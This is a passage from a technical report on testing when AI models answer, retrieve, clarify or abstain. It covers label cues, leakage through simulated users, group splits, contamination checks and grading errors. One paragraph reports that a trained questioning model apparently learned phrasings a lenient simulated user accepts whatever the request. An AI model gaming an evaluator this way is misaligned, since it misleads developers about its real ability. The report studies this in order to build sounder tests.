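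Labels from repeated sampling are different because a question and its paraphrase may not receive the same one. Under the earlier rule, a question that a model answers correctly 70% of the time has a 38% chance of being labelled "answer". If a paraphrase is equally difficult and gets its own ten attempts, both or neither will be labelled "answer" only about 53% of the time, so memorising one label helps little with the other. Labels are stable for questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so paraphrases of those questions will inflate the score much more reliably.

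## Cues that reveal the label

A model can score well on a test without judging when to answer, retrieve, clarify or abstain, even if the test shares no questions, passages or seed items with the training set. This happens when developers get the examples for each label in a different way, because each method leaves its own traces in the text. Suppose a company takes its "answer" examples from employees' real questions about its handbook, has an LLM write the "clarify" examples, and borrows the "abstain" examples from a collection of contracts. A model can then score well by telling employees' hurried writing from an LLM's, and handbook passages from contracts.

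*Label cues* are surface features that let a model predict the label without the reasoning the label is meant to reflect. They predict the label as well in the test set as in the training set, because both sets come from the same process.

| Cue | How it could get into the leave assistant's data |
|---|---|
| Length | Writers make questions ambiguous by deleting a phrase, so "clarify" questions are shorter |
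| Phrasing | Annotators who need unanswerable questions keep asking for the "exact" figure |
| Generator style | An LLM writes only the "clarify" questions, with perfect punctuation |
| Number of documents | "Clarify" examples contain two handbook pages and "answer" examples contain one |
| Source dataset | Every "abstain" example comes from the contracts |

A perfect score on part of a test, such as the one on the half of ClariEdge with documents, is a good reason to look for a cue that reveals the label.

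### Hiding part of the input

The best-known precedent comes from *natural language inference*, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Gururangan and colleagues gave models only the hypotheses from a dataset called SNLI. The models chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Poliak and colleagues found the same problem across ten datasets. People had written SNLI's hypotheses to fit a requested label, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to use "nobody" or "not". A test that hides part of the input the task requires is called a *partial-input baseline*.

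ShARC, the dataset of questions about government rules, has cues in the shape of its conversations. According to *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (2018), it contains 948 rule texts, each with a tree of yes-or-no follow-up questions, and every step of every tree becomes an example. The system must answer yes or no, ask the next question, or say that the rule is irrelevant. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, wrote a program that does this without understanding the rule:

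1. If nobody has asked a follow-up question, the user has given no background, and the question shares few words with the rule, say "irrelevant".
2. Otherwise, if the rule has more clauses than there have been follow-up questions, ask about the next clause.
3. Otherwise, repeat the user's last yes or no.

The last step works because the final answer matched the user's last reply in 74.6% of the training examples with a yes-or-no answer. The researchers compared the program with three neural models, all now old, on the original validation set and on a version in which they had shuffled the earlier turns of about a fifth of the conversations. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

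| System | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.7 | 58.5 |
| BiSon | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| E3 | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-QA | 68.6 | 63.4 |

The neural models scored only 2 to 5 points higher than the rules, and shuffling hurt them nearly as much as it hurt the rules. Shuffling left most conversations unchanged, so an overall drop of 4 to 5 points means a drop of 20 to 26 points on the conversations it changed. Some of that drop may be due to the odd conversations shuffling produced, in which the system keeps asking questions after a "no" has settled the matter. Training on a modified dataset with weaker patterns nearly closed the gap for BERT-QA, which then scored 66.5% on the original set and 66.3% on the shuffled one.

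Some of these patterns also hold in real conversations. A system that has asked about every clause should usually stop asking, so counting clauses is a partly valid way to decide when to stop. It becomes a shortcut if the system counts clauses instead of reading the replies.

### Six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues looked for cues in benchmarks about truth and factual error. They reduced each answer to six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it starts with one, how much hedging it contains, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. They then used a simple classifier (logistic regression) to separate correct answers from incorrect ones using only these numbers, without the questions.

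They measured the classifier's success by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. If it scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC is more informative than accuracy when one label is common, because a classifier that always chooses a label covering 90% of examples has an accuracy of 0.9 but an AUC of 0.5.

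The audit covered TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of common misconceptions, and 13 others. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | AUC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers with false ones written by an LLM. The accurate answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2, so length alone is enough to tell most of them apart. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem. MedHallu also pairs reference answers with false ones written by an LLM, but word count alone reaches only 0.710 there, so other features of style also help distinguish the answers.

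In TruthfulQA, the main cue is negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, and removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592. This cue is partly legitimate, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, but a model that had only learned to prefer "nothing" would be wrong whenever something does happen.

These features describe answers, but a model chooses an action based on the prompt. An audit of an action dataset should therefore measure features of the question, the conversation and the documents. Features of the answers also matter when the model has to pick among prewritten responses, as in When2Call.

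### Removing the cues

The cleaning method that Namjoo and colleagues propose, Audit-Prune, works on paired answers:

1. Fit the classifier and find how correct and incorrect answers differ on average.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it follows that pattern, giving more weight to the features the classifier uses most.
3. Remove the highest-scoring pair and refit, repeating until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit.
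4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC over the limit.

A limit of 0.53 kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. Losses varied by topic, and only 1 of the 10 pairs about politics and 3 of the 16 about nutrition remained.

A low AUC on the cleaned set is weak evidence by itself, since the method removes pairs until those six features no longer predict the label. A better test used 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer and had more negation and hedging. The researchers trained nine classifiers built on language models, once on the full TruthfulQA and once on the cleaned version. Eight did better after training on the cleaned version, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers,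 cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine. Cleaning seems to have made the classifiers more reliable on unusual answers without making them better at recognising truth.

Removing examples is a problem for an action dataset, which may have few "abstain" examples to spare. Adding the missing combinations, such as short, clear questions and long, ambiguous ones, weakens a length cue without discarding any examples.

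### When the source gives the label

PassiveQA, a single-author preprint from April 2026, is a useful case to audit because Baidya describes its construction in detail. Besides ShARC and QuAC, it draws on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and ContractNLI, which asks whether a confidentiality agreement supports a given statement. The paper gives the counts only in part. These are rounded, with some calculated from percentages:

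| Source | All | Answer | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ContractNLI | 7,000 | 4,300 | 0 | 2,700 |
| ShARC | 14,000 | Not given | Not given | 1,256 |
| QuAC | 26,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Total | 61,000 | 30,400 | 17,600 | 12,900 |

All HotpotQA examples are labelled "answer", and they make up 46% of the examples with that label. Even without the missing counts, a simple rule gives a minimum estimate of how much the source reveals about the label. The rule predicts "answer" for every example from HotpotQA and ContractNLI, and "ask" for every example from ShARC and QuAC. It gets all the "ask" examples right, because they all come from ShARC and QuAC, as well as 18,300 "answer" examples. Its accuracy is therefore 59% (35,900 of 61,000), compared with 50% for always answering. Its macro F1 is 0.44, even though it never abstains.

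The best source-only rule may do better. The paper's table has a dash under "answer" for ShARC. If the dash means zero, we can work out QuAC's counts by subtraction, and a rule that asks for clarification only on ShARC questions scores 71%. But Baidya says ShARC's yes-or-no replies became "answer" examples, so the dash may just mean he didn't list them.

A model can use this cue without seeing the source's name. Questions average about 18 words in HotpotQA and ContractNLI and about 7 in ShARC and QuAC, so a model that answered long questions and asked for clarification on short ones would roughly imitate the rule.

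The question is also a cue in ContractNLI. Every contract has questions about the same 17 kinds of clause, and 85.8% of contracts don't mention the clause on reverse engineering. A model that always abstains on that question will usually be right without reading the contract. Baidya presents one such case as an example of correct abstention.

### What QuAC's flag means

Only ShARC and QuAC supply "ask" examples. QuAC's come from its "follow-up" flag, which encourages the person asking to continue. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) introduced the flag so that a "teacher" who can see a section of a Wikipedia article could steer a "student" who can't. *DoQA* (2020), a later dataset, borrowed the flag and uses it in the same way. *Conversational Machine Comprehension* (2020), a literature review, notes that QuAC has no clarification dialogues.

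ShARC can supply at most 12,700 of the 17,600 "ask" examples. At least 4,900 (28%) must therefore come from QuAC, where the label means something else.

This may help explain why the fine-tuned model did worst on "ask", with an F1 of 32.6, compared with 71.2 for "answer" and 63.4 for "abstain". Baidya mainly blames a length limit that cut off long conversations, because accuracy was 78.4% on single questions and 25.6% in conversations. But HotpotQA and ContractNLI contain only single questions, while QuAC consists of conversations, so the gap could equally reflect easy source cues in the single questions and mislabelled examples in the conversations.

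### Labels inside the prompt

The fine-tuned model's prompt includes the list of missing facts, which is empty for every "answer" example. It also contains some statements from a *knowledge graph*, a network of names joined by relations, such as "Bloc Party, release, Silent Alarm". These statements depend on the correct label too:

- "Ask" examples receive extra statements saying that something "requires" an unknown, and the program deletes such statements from "answer" examples.
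- A filter discards "answer" examples for which the graph returned nothing. In the test set, 39% of examples have no graph statements, and by this rule none of those should be labelled "answer".

A deployed system couldn't prepare its prompts this way, because it would need to know the right action first.

The test prompts may not have followed the rules exactly. One of Baidya's error examples is an "answer" question whose prompt includes a "requires" statement that the program should have deleted. An F1 of 71.2 on "answer" is also low for a model that only had to check whether a list was empty. The size of the inflation is therefore unknown.

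The test labels may have affected the graph too. Baidya adjusted the weights of its connections using 273,809 combinations of a question, a document and a correct action. He raised a connection's weight by 0.20 for "answer" and 0.05 for "ask", and lowered it by 0.10 for "abstain". He also added the unknowns from every "ask" example. He doesn't say that he left out test items, and he describes splitting the data into training and test sets as a later step, so leakage is likely but not proven. The weights only help choose which statements to show, so they would probably reveal less than the unknowns, which can appear in the prompt.

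### The reported gain

The reported gain of 20.3 points in macro F1 is problematic because the systems had different test items and different inputs. The earlier systems received retrieved passages without the list of missing facts. Only the fine-tuned model's test set was filtered, which left it with just 24% "answer" examples.

The size of each test is unclear. The earlier systems' test should contain 300 "abstain" cases, but the paper's error counts refer to 100 for the first system and 150 for the third. The fine-tuned model's error analysis mentions 30 "ask" cases, but the test set has 2,025. According to the abstract, the fine-tuned model also lowered the rate of false answers from 42.7% to 33.8%, but in the results table the 33.8% belongs to an earlier system that used hand-set rules.

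Recall on "abstain" rose from 13.3% to 58.1%, so fine-tuning may well have taught the model something useful. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from judgement about missing information. A fair comparison would give both systems the same questions and remove every field that depends on the label.

### Leakage through a simulated user

Developers often test clarifying questions by having an LLM play the user who answers them. If the LLM reveals more than the question asked for, a poor question scores as well as a good one. Suppose the LLM plays an employee, and its instructions include both her country and the correct allowance. The assistant asks "Could you tell me more?" and receives "I work in Portugal, so it should be 24 weeks." The assistant can now answer correctly without having worked out what was missing.

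Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues call this *oracle leakage* in their October 2026 preprint, *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*. They studied requests for database queries, such as "list the top earners", which doesn't say how many people to list or what counts as earnings. One model asks questions, a simulated user replies, and another model writes the query. Running the query shows whether it is right.

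The simulated user first decides which missing details a question asks about, then supplies them. It can leak by giving credit for a detail the question didn't address, or by adding information in the reply.

To detect undeserved credit, the researchers showed the questioning model an unrelated request. Its questions should then rarely match the details missing from the real request, although a very general question might. On the AmbiTab-AmbiQT dataset, these misdirected questions earned credit for 9.9% of the missing details when Qwen3-14B simulated the user and 70.9% when Gemma-3-27B did. With the correct request, the final query was right 57.7% of the time with Qwen and 69.3% with Gemma. Some of that difference in accuracy may come from leakage rather than better questions, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much.

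Showing the simulated user the correct query increased the success attributable to extra information in its replies on most of the datasets tested, by as much as 10.4 percentage points in one comparison. Developers should therefore give a simulated user only the facts a real user would know, not the reference answer.

Training can also reinforce habits that a lenient simulated user rewards. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the questioning model with a deterministic program as the user, rewarding it for covering the missing details without wasting questions. Average success across six datasets rose from 50.4% to 54.6%. But when Gemma later played the user on AmbiTab-AmbiQT, credit for misdirected questions rose by 11.0 points, compared with 3.7 under the deterministic program. The model had apparently learned phrasings that Gemma accepts whatever the request is. This was a single training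 run, so another might give different results.

A model's success rate is easier to interpret alongside the rates with no questions and with every missing detail supplied. On AmbiTab-Bird, success was 26.3% with no questions, 66.7% with the untrained model's questions and 86.2% with every missing detail, so better questions could have added up to 19.5 points. On AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact, success hardly changed between the three conditions because the queries themselves were too difficult, so a low score there is weak evidence that the questions were poor.

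### What the diagnostic tests show

Developers can look for label cues by training simple classifiers on one part of each example and comparing their scores with the score from always choosing the most common label. Related examples have to stay together in either the training set or the test set, or the classifiers may succeed by memorising them.

A **question-only** classifier receives the user's question without the conversation, documents or tools. Its accuracy can't exceed 25% on the four versions of the parental-leave question, because they all have the same wording. A high score on a whole dataset means that the wording predicts the label, but the connection may be legitimate. For example, the wording alone shows that "What is 15% of 240?" needs no documents and that a question about the 2030 World Cup has no answer yet. A large language model will pick up more of these legitimate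 connections, so a simple word-based classifier is better for finding cues.

A low score from a model that sees only the question rules out only cues in the question itself. Namjoo and colleagues cite a warning by Feng and colleagues that partial-input tests miss cues that exist only in the combination of parts. ShARC has such a cue, which the program used by comparing the number of clauses in the rule with the number of questions already asked.

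A **source-only** baseline needs no training, only a table of labels by source. A high score means that a model could do well if it can recognise where an example came from. Developers can check this by training a classifier to predict the source from the prompt. A low score means that the sources have similar mixes of labels, but there may still be strong cues within each source, like the reverse-engineering clause in ContractNLI.

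A length-only classifier takes only counts as input, such as words in the question, words in the documents, number of documents and number of turns. A high score can reflect a legitimate signal, because longer requests often leave less out. Comparing the main model's accuracy on questions of similar length helps show whether it has learned anything besides length. A low score can be misleading if the classifier can only fit a steady trend. For example, if the shortest and longest questions both need clarification, logistic regression on length may miss this pattern, while a larger model could easily learn it.

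**Minimal pairs.** The three classifiers find cues in the dataset, but the trained model may ignore those cues. Minimal pairs test the model itself. If it gets both halves of most pairs right, it is responding to the detail that changed, even if the dataset also contains cues. But if developers made every pair by deleting a phrase, the model may be responding only to length. A low score usually means that the model overlooked the detail, but someone should first read a sample of the failures to check that the pairs are labelled correctly.

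## Splitting, auditing and reporting a held-out test

A random split assigns each record to the training or test set separately, so two versions of the same question can easily end up on opposite sides. A *group split* keeps related records together:

1. Link every pair of records that share a seed item, conversation, passage or entity, or whose texts are more similar than a chosen threshold.
2. Find the *connected components*. Two records are in the same component if a chain of links connects them, even if they have no direct link.
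3. Assign whole components to training or test at random until the test set is large enough.
4. Check that no link runs between the two sets.
5. Write paraphrases, minimal pairs and other variants, using only seed items from the same side.

Variants come last because a paraphrase may differ so much from its original that step 1 fails to link them. The same rule applies when an LLM writes training data, because including a test question in its prompt as an example may make the new data resemble the test.

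Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, use this procedure for proteins and other molecules, which come in families with similar structures and properties. A model can score well on a random split by recognising a molecule's family and predicting the family's average. Versions of one seed item form a family in the same way.

Here are eight records from the company assistant:

| Record | Question | Label | Handbook page | Mentions Lisbon |
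|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How much parental leave do I get?" | Clarify | Leave | No |
| 2 | The same question, from an employee in Lisbon | Answer | Leave | Yes |
| 3 | "Can contractors take parental leave?" | Abstain | Leave | No |
| 4 | "Can I claim for a taxi from Lisbon airport?" | Answer | Travel | Yes |
| 5 | "Do you refund taxi fares?" | Retrieve | None | No |
| 6 | "Are taxi fares refundable?" | Answer | Travel | No |
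| 7 | "When does the Lisbon office close?" | Answer | Opening hours | Yes |
| 8 | "Who runs the Lisbon office?" | Retrieve | None | Yes |

If we leave aside the entity, Lisbon, for now, the components are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7} and {8}. Records 1, 2 and 3 share a page, as do 4 and 6. Record 5 is a paraphrase of 6, which connects it to 4 even though 4 and 5 have no direct link. Putting 7 and 8 in the test set gives it a quarter of the data.

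That test would contain no "clarify" or "abstain" examples. With more components, developers can balance the labels by grouping the components before splitting them. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a paper on detecting plagiarism, groups components by how many positive and negative pairs they contain, then puts a fifth of each group in the test. Positive pairs make up 70% of each set.

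### When everything is connected

Linking the records that mention Lisbon (2, 4, 7 and 8) merges all four components into one, which cannot be split.

This also happens with real data. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined Doc2Dial, a dataset based on government-service documents. The largest component held 1.3% of the data when they linked passages with nearly the same text, 1.6% when they linked passages from the same document, and 98.8% when they used both kinds of link. The likely cause is that official pages repeat stock sentences, although they couldn't separate this from the effect of the total number of links. In another dataset, WIQA, the largest component held only 1.5% even with both kinds of link.

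One remedy is to ignore links that are too common to reveal much, such as a stock sentence or the name of a large office. The score then no longer measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar office.

Lavertu and colleagues suggest dividing a large component into *communities*, which have many internal links and few external ones, and assigning those instead. They then delete any training record that still has a link to a test record. In the example, with records 7 and 8 in the test, records 2 and 4 are deleted because they mention Lisbon, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 6 for training.

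Developers can also put the large components in training and draw the test from the small ones. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) did this with its 37 most complex components. However, the test then over-represents isolated, unusual records.

Lobandi and colleagues avoided long chains by building each group of photographs around a central image and including only images whose 64-bit fingerprints differed from the central image's by at most 6 bits. But two nearly identical images can end up in different groups if only one is close enough to the centre. The paper's leakage rate, which counts test images with a group mate in training, is zero by construction and misses such pairs. Searching the whole training set for each test item's nearest neighbour, regardless of group, can find them.

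### Finding near matches

Suppose the training set contains "How much parental leave do I get?" *Exact matching* finds only test questions identical to this one. *N-gram matching* looks for shared sequences of words, often five at a time. Shared five-word sequences cover seven of the nine words (78%) in the test question "How much parental leave do I get in Portugal?", but none in the paraphrase "What's my parental leave allowance?" *Embedding search* would probably find the paraphrase, because it represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists.

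| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Verbatim copies | Anything with a changed word |
| Five-word sequences | Copies with small edits | Paraphrases, and questions shorter than five words |
| Embedding search | Many paraphrases | Paraphrases below the threshold, and links that don't show in the wording |
| Human review | Pairs that really test the same thing | Pairs that no search brought to the reviewer's attention |

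People can't review every pair of training and test records. With 5,000 training records and 500 test records, there are 2.5 million pairs, which would take almost 7,000 hours at ten seconds each. Reviewers have to start from the closest matches that a program finds.

Developers should compare questions and documents separately. If a record contains a seven-word question and an 800-word page, comparing whole records mostly measures how similar the pages are.

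In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all three automatic methods. They looked first for identical text, then for items with more than 30% of their words in shared five-word sequences, and finally for items with an embedding similarity above 0.85. The contamination scores for twelve benchmarks were all 0.009 or lower.

These low scores offer limited reassurance because the procedure compared the benchmarks with the validation set, not with the synthetic training data. One model wrote instructions for another, which generated the training examples, and the first model earned a reward when an example looked likely to improve performance on the validation set. For medicine, the validation set was the test split of MedQA, an exam dataset that was also one of the benchmarks. If the benchmark used the same split, the method selected training data for its expected effect on the test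 questions, and comparing the training and test texts might not reveal this. However, if the splits were the same, exact matching should have flagged every question, so the low MedQA contamination score is puzzling.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, removed training patents that shared a family identifier with any validation or test patent. Patents for the same invention share this identifier, which works much like a seed identifier. They then removed near-duplicates using TF–IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. The same word check removed 0.3–0.8% of the LLM-written patents. Finally, an embedding search found no LLM-written patent with a similarity above 0.88 to any real test patent.

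They also tested whether the classifier relied on category names in the patents, because the LLM had seen those names when it wrote them. Masking the names lowered the classifier's micro F1 (an F1 score calculated over all the labels together) from 0.702 to 0.654, so the names explained only a small part of its performance.

A published check should include its threshold and the number of records it removed. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedding filter for a dataset of about 1.5 million instructions but gives neither figure.

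### What each test can show

A group split tests a model on new items, but those items may still come from the same sources and authors as the training data. To support a broader claim, developers have to hold out something broader:

| Claim | What to keep out of training | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Works on new items | Whole components | Sources, authors and label cues |
| Works on new entities | Every record about certain people, products or offices | The form of the questions |
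| Works on new sources | An entire dataset or document collection | Popular facts and subjects |
| Works in new domains | A subject, such as all questions about travel | The procedure for writing examples |
| Works with new generators | Everything written by one LLM | Seed items and instructions |
| Works at later dates | Everything after a cut-off date | Questions that people ask every year |

Changing one of these doesn't change the others. ClariEdge's banking and telecoms tests, for example, covered new domains but used the same procedure to write the hard negatives.

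Yousefiramandi and Cooney repeated part of their experiment on scientific abstracts, training new classifiers for the purpose. With the smallest training set, synthetic data raised micro F1 from 0.309 to 0.496. This suggests that the method works outside patents, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on patents can sort abstracts.

### A test on new entities

*It's All Training* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. To see how one of the models, Baguettotron-MoE, handled unfamiliar subjects, the researchers asked it "What do you know about…?" for 500 subjects from those articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles, matched on page views and subject type. They also tested OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on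 web text.

| | In the training articles | Held out | Held out, title never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE: abstained | 19.8% | 66.8% | 74.2% |
| Baguettotron-MoE: precision | 81.8% | 61.7% | 55.2% |
| OLMoE: abstained | 0.8% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| OLMoE: precision | 82.7% | 81.1% | 77.5% |

Precision here is the share of checkable facts that Wikipedia supported, counting only replies in which the model attempted an answer.

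Baguettotron-MoE abstained far more often on unfamiliar subjects, so it had learned more than a list of names to refuse. But it still answered a third of those questions, and 38% of the checkable claims in its answers contradicted Wikipedia.

The comparison with OLMoE is mainly useful as a check on the test. OLMoE's precision hardly changed between the first two groups, which suggests that the held-out subjects weren't much harder to describe. The comparison doesn't show which model is better at recognising what it doesn't know, because OLMoE had probably read about many of these subjects on the web.

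The last column comes from a search of the training text for the 600 held-out titles. Keeping an article out of the training data doesn't remove every mention of its subject, and 298 of the titles appeared at least once, though many of the matches were generic phrases such as "The 1".

### A test on a new dataset

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a system on TriviaQA questions to answer from memory or say "I don't know", then tested it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong answer lost *t* and abstaining scored zero. The team averaged the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 on the scale used earlier.

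The untuned model, Qwen3-14B, produced every candidate answer for the filters. The basic filter prompted the same model to judge whether its answer was true, then used 500 calibration questions to turn the response into a probability. The filter showed the answer only if this probability was above the threshold. The *selector* was a version of the model with added parameters, trained on 8,000 answers to predict which were correct.

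| System | TriviaQA: utility | Answered | Wrong | Natural Questions: utility | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Untuned model with basic filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | None | 0 | 0% | None |

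"Wrong" is the share of the system's answers that were incorrect.

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the basic filter and made fewer errors among its answers. On Natural Questions, it was still better than the filter on average across thresholds, but a system that always said "I don't know" would have beaten both, which a test on TriviaQA alone would not have shown. At the 0.85 threshold, however, the filter lost less than the selector on Natural Questions because it gave only one answer, which was wrong.

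The basic filter is an important baseline. On TriviaQA, the selector raised utility by 0.184 over the untuned model but by only 0.018 over the basic filter. The researchers also fitted a filter to the selector's 8,000 training labels without training any new parameters in the model. This filter did no better than the basic one, so the extra labels alone don't explain the selector's advantage.

The patent study used a similar control, repeating its 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the one with synthetic patents added. Adding synthetic patents raised micro F1 from 0.120 to 0.702, while repeating the real ones raised it to 0.678. Enlarging the training set with copies therefore produced nearly all of the gain.

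### What a report should contain

A reader should expect a report on a held-out test to include:

- separate scores for items with and without near matches in training;
- the recall for each action, with the number of examples behind it;
- the scores of policies that always take the same action;
- the untuned model's score on the same items, with the same instructions and context;
- the average utility, with every penalty stated.

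After a group split, no test item should have a training match above the similarity threshold, but some will have matches just below it. Developers can sort the test items by similarity to their nearest neighbour in training and compare scores on the closest third and the most distant third. Reporting the untuned model's scores on both thirds helps show whether one is easier even without tuning.

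The confusion matrix from the beginning of this report shows why the one-action policies and utilities matter. The table uses the same utility values as before (1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, −0.1 for a search and −0.2 for a question). It assumes that the model abstains after an unhelpful search or reply and always answers correctly when it has the information it needs.

| Policy | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Utility per question |
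|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Always answer | 0.60 | 0.19 | −0.60 |
| Always retrieve | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Always clarify | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Always abstain | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |

The model has by far the best accuracy and macro F1, but always searching first is much more useful. The model answered 16 times when it should have done something else, which lost 48 points in total, while a needless search loses only 0.1 points.

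This result depends on what happens after an unhelpful search. If the systems gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, the model and the policy of always searching would both score about 0.10. The report should therefore state both the penalties and the assumptions about later steps.

The untuned model's prompt should also show the kind of response the test requires, because the untuned model in *Abstain-R1* abstained far more often when its prompt included worked examples.

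### Errors in the grading

Tests of written answers often rely on a program or another LLM as the grader. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers is correct. The grader accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

reported accuracy = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 61%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but the better model still comes first.

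Grader errors are worse when they affect the two models differently. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of their right answers, but it accepts 5% of one model's wrong answers and 20% of the other's because they sound more confident. The models then score 68% and 72.5%, a difference due entirely to the grader.

People should grade a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the automatic grades. They can then compare the two sets of grades to estimate *s*, the share of correct answers that the automatic grader marks correct, and *f*, the share of incorrect answers that it marks correct. The model's true accuracy is estimated as (reported accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). A sample chosen for difficult cases can reveal grading mistakes but can't be used to estimate these rates.

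Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses that a program had graded by exact matching. Of the 62 it had marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 correct and could not decide on three. The sample wasn't random, so this doesn't show that most answers marked wrong in the full test were correct. Correcting the reviewed grades hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. The review was also limited because an LLM proposed the grades and the reviewer could see the reference answers.

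Graders can also mistake one action for another. In *It's All Training*, an LLM and a simple search for refusal phrases agreed on whether a response was an attempt or an abstention 90.5% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over invented answers that also contained a disclaimer.

Baguettotron-MoE's precision on held-out subjects was 61.7% when the researchers counted only attempted answers, and 76.7% when they included refusals. A refusal such as "I have no reliable information about this person" still contains statements for a fact-checking program to grade. The program couldn't settle about half of the statements in the model's refusals, but it marked 87% of the rest as supported.

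Even a low grader error rate can distort the score for a rare action. Suppose 8 of 100 questions call for abstaining and a model chooses the right action every time. If the grader labels all eight abstentions correctly but mislabels 5% of the other 92 replies as abstentions, it adds an average of 4.6 false abstentions. The model's measured precision on "abstain" is then about 63% instead of 100%.

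### Variants are not independent

Suppose a test has 600 records, three from each of 200 seed items. A model that misunderstands one version of a question will often misunderstand the others, so the test contains less information than 600 unrelated questions would. The *effective sample size* is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of records, *m* is the number of variants per seed and *r* is the correlation between the model's results on two variants of the same seed. If *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 600 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 300. If the model always gets either all three variants right or all three wrong, *r* is 1 and the effective size is 200, the number of seeds.

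The formula follows from the variance of an average. If the results were independent, that variance would be the variance of one result divided by *n*. But each result is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its seed, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 3.2 points with 600 independent records and 4.5 points with 300. The loss of precision is larger for a test like *RefusalBench*, which has about 1,500 examples from 100 original questions. If examples from the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would carry as much information as about 188 independent examples, or about 395 if the correlation were 0.2.

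A model's results on the two items in a minimal pair can be negatively correlated. A model that always asks for clarification gets exactly one item right in every answer-or-clarify pair, so it scores 50% no matter which pairs the test contains. The correlation also differs from model to model, so no single effective sample size applies to all of them.

Developers can avoid estimating the correlation by using a *bootstrap*. A program draws seeds at random from the test, with replacement, and keeps all the variants of each seed it draws. It calculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times and measures how much the scores vary. *It's All Training* resampled subjects instead of individual facts for this reason. If several seeds share a handbook page, the program should resample whole components. To compare two models, it should use the same draws for both, as Terven and colleagues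 did.

### Private tests

Keeping a test's questions and labels private makes later models much less likely to train on them, but also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or checking for cues. One compromise is to publish part of the test and keep a matched part private. If a new model does much better on the published part than older models' results would suggest, it may have seen those questions in training.

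Testing a model that runs on another company's servers means sending that company the questions. The company may keep them, so a private test needs either an agreement about storing and training on the questions, or new questions regularly.

Repeated use can also inflate scores, even on a private test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test with an effective sample size of 300 and reports the best score. That score will be about four percentage points too high on average if the versions' random errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same questions. Terven and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that any training recipe chosen in light of their results needs a new test set.

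Keeping the test private also doesn't remove label cues, such as the style of an LLM that wrote every "clarify" question in both the training set and the test.

### When separation is too strict

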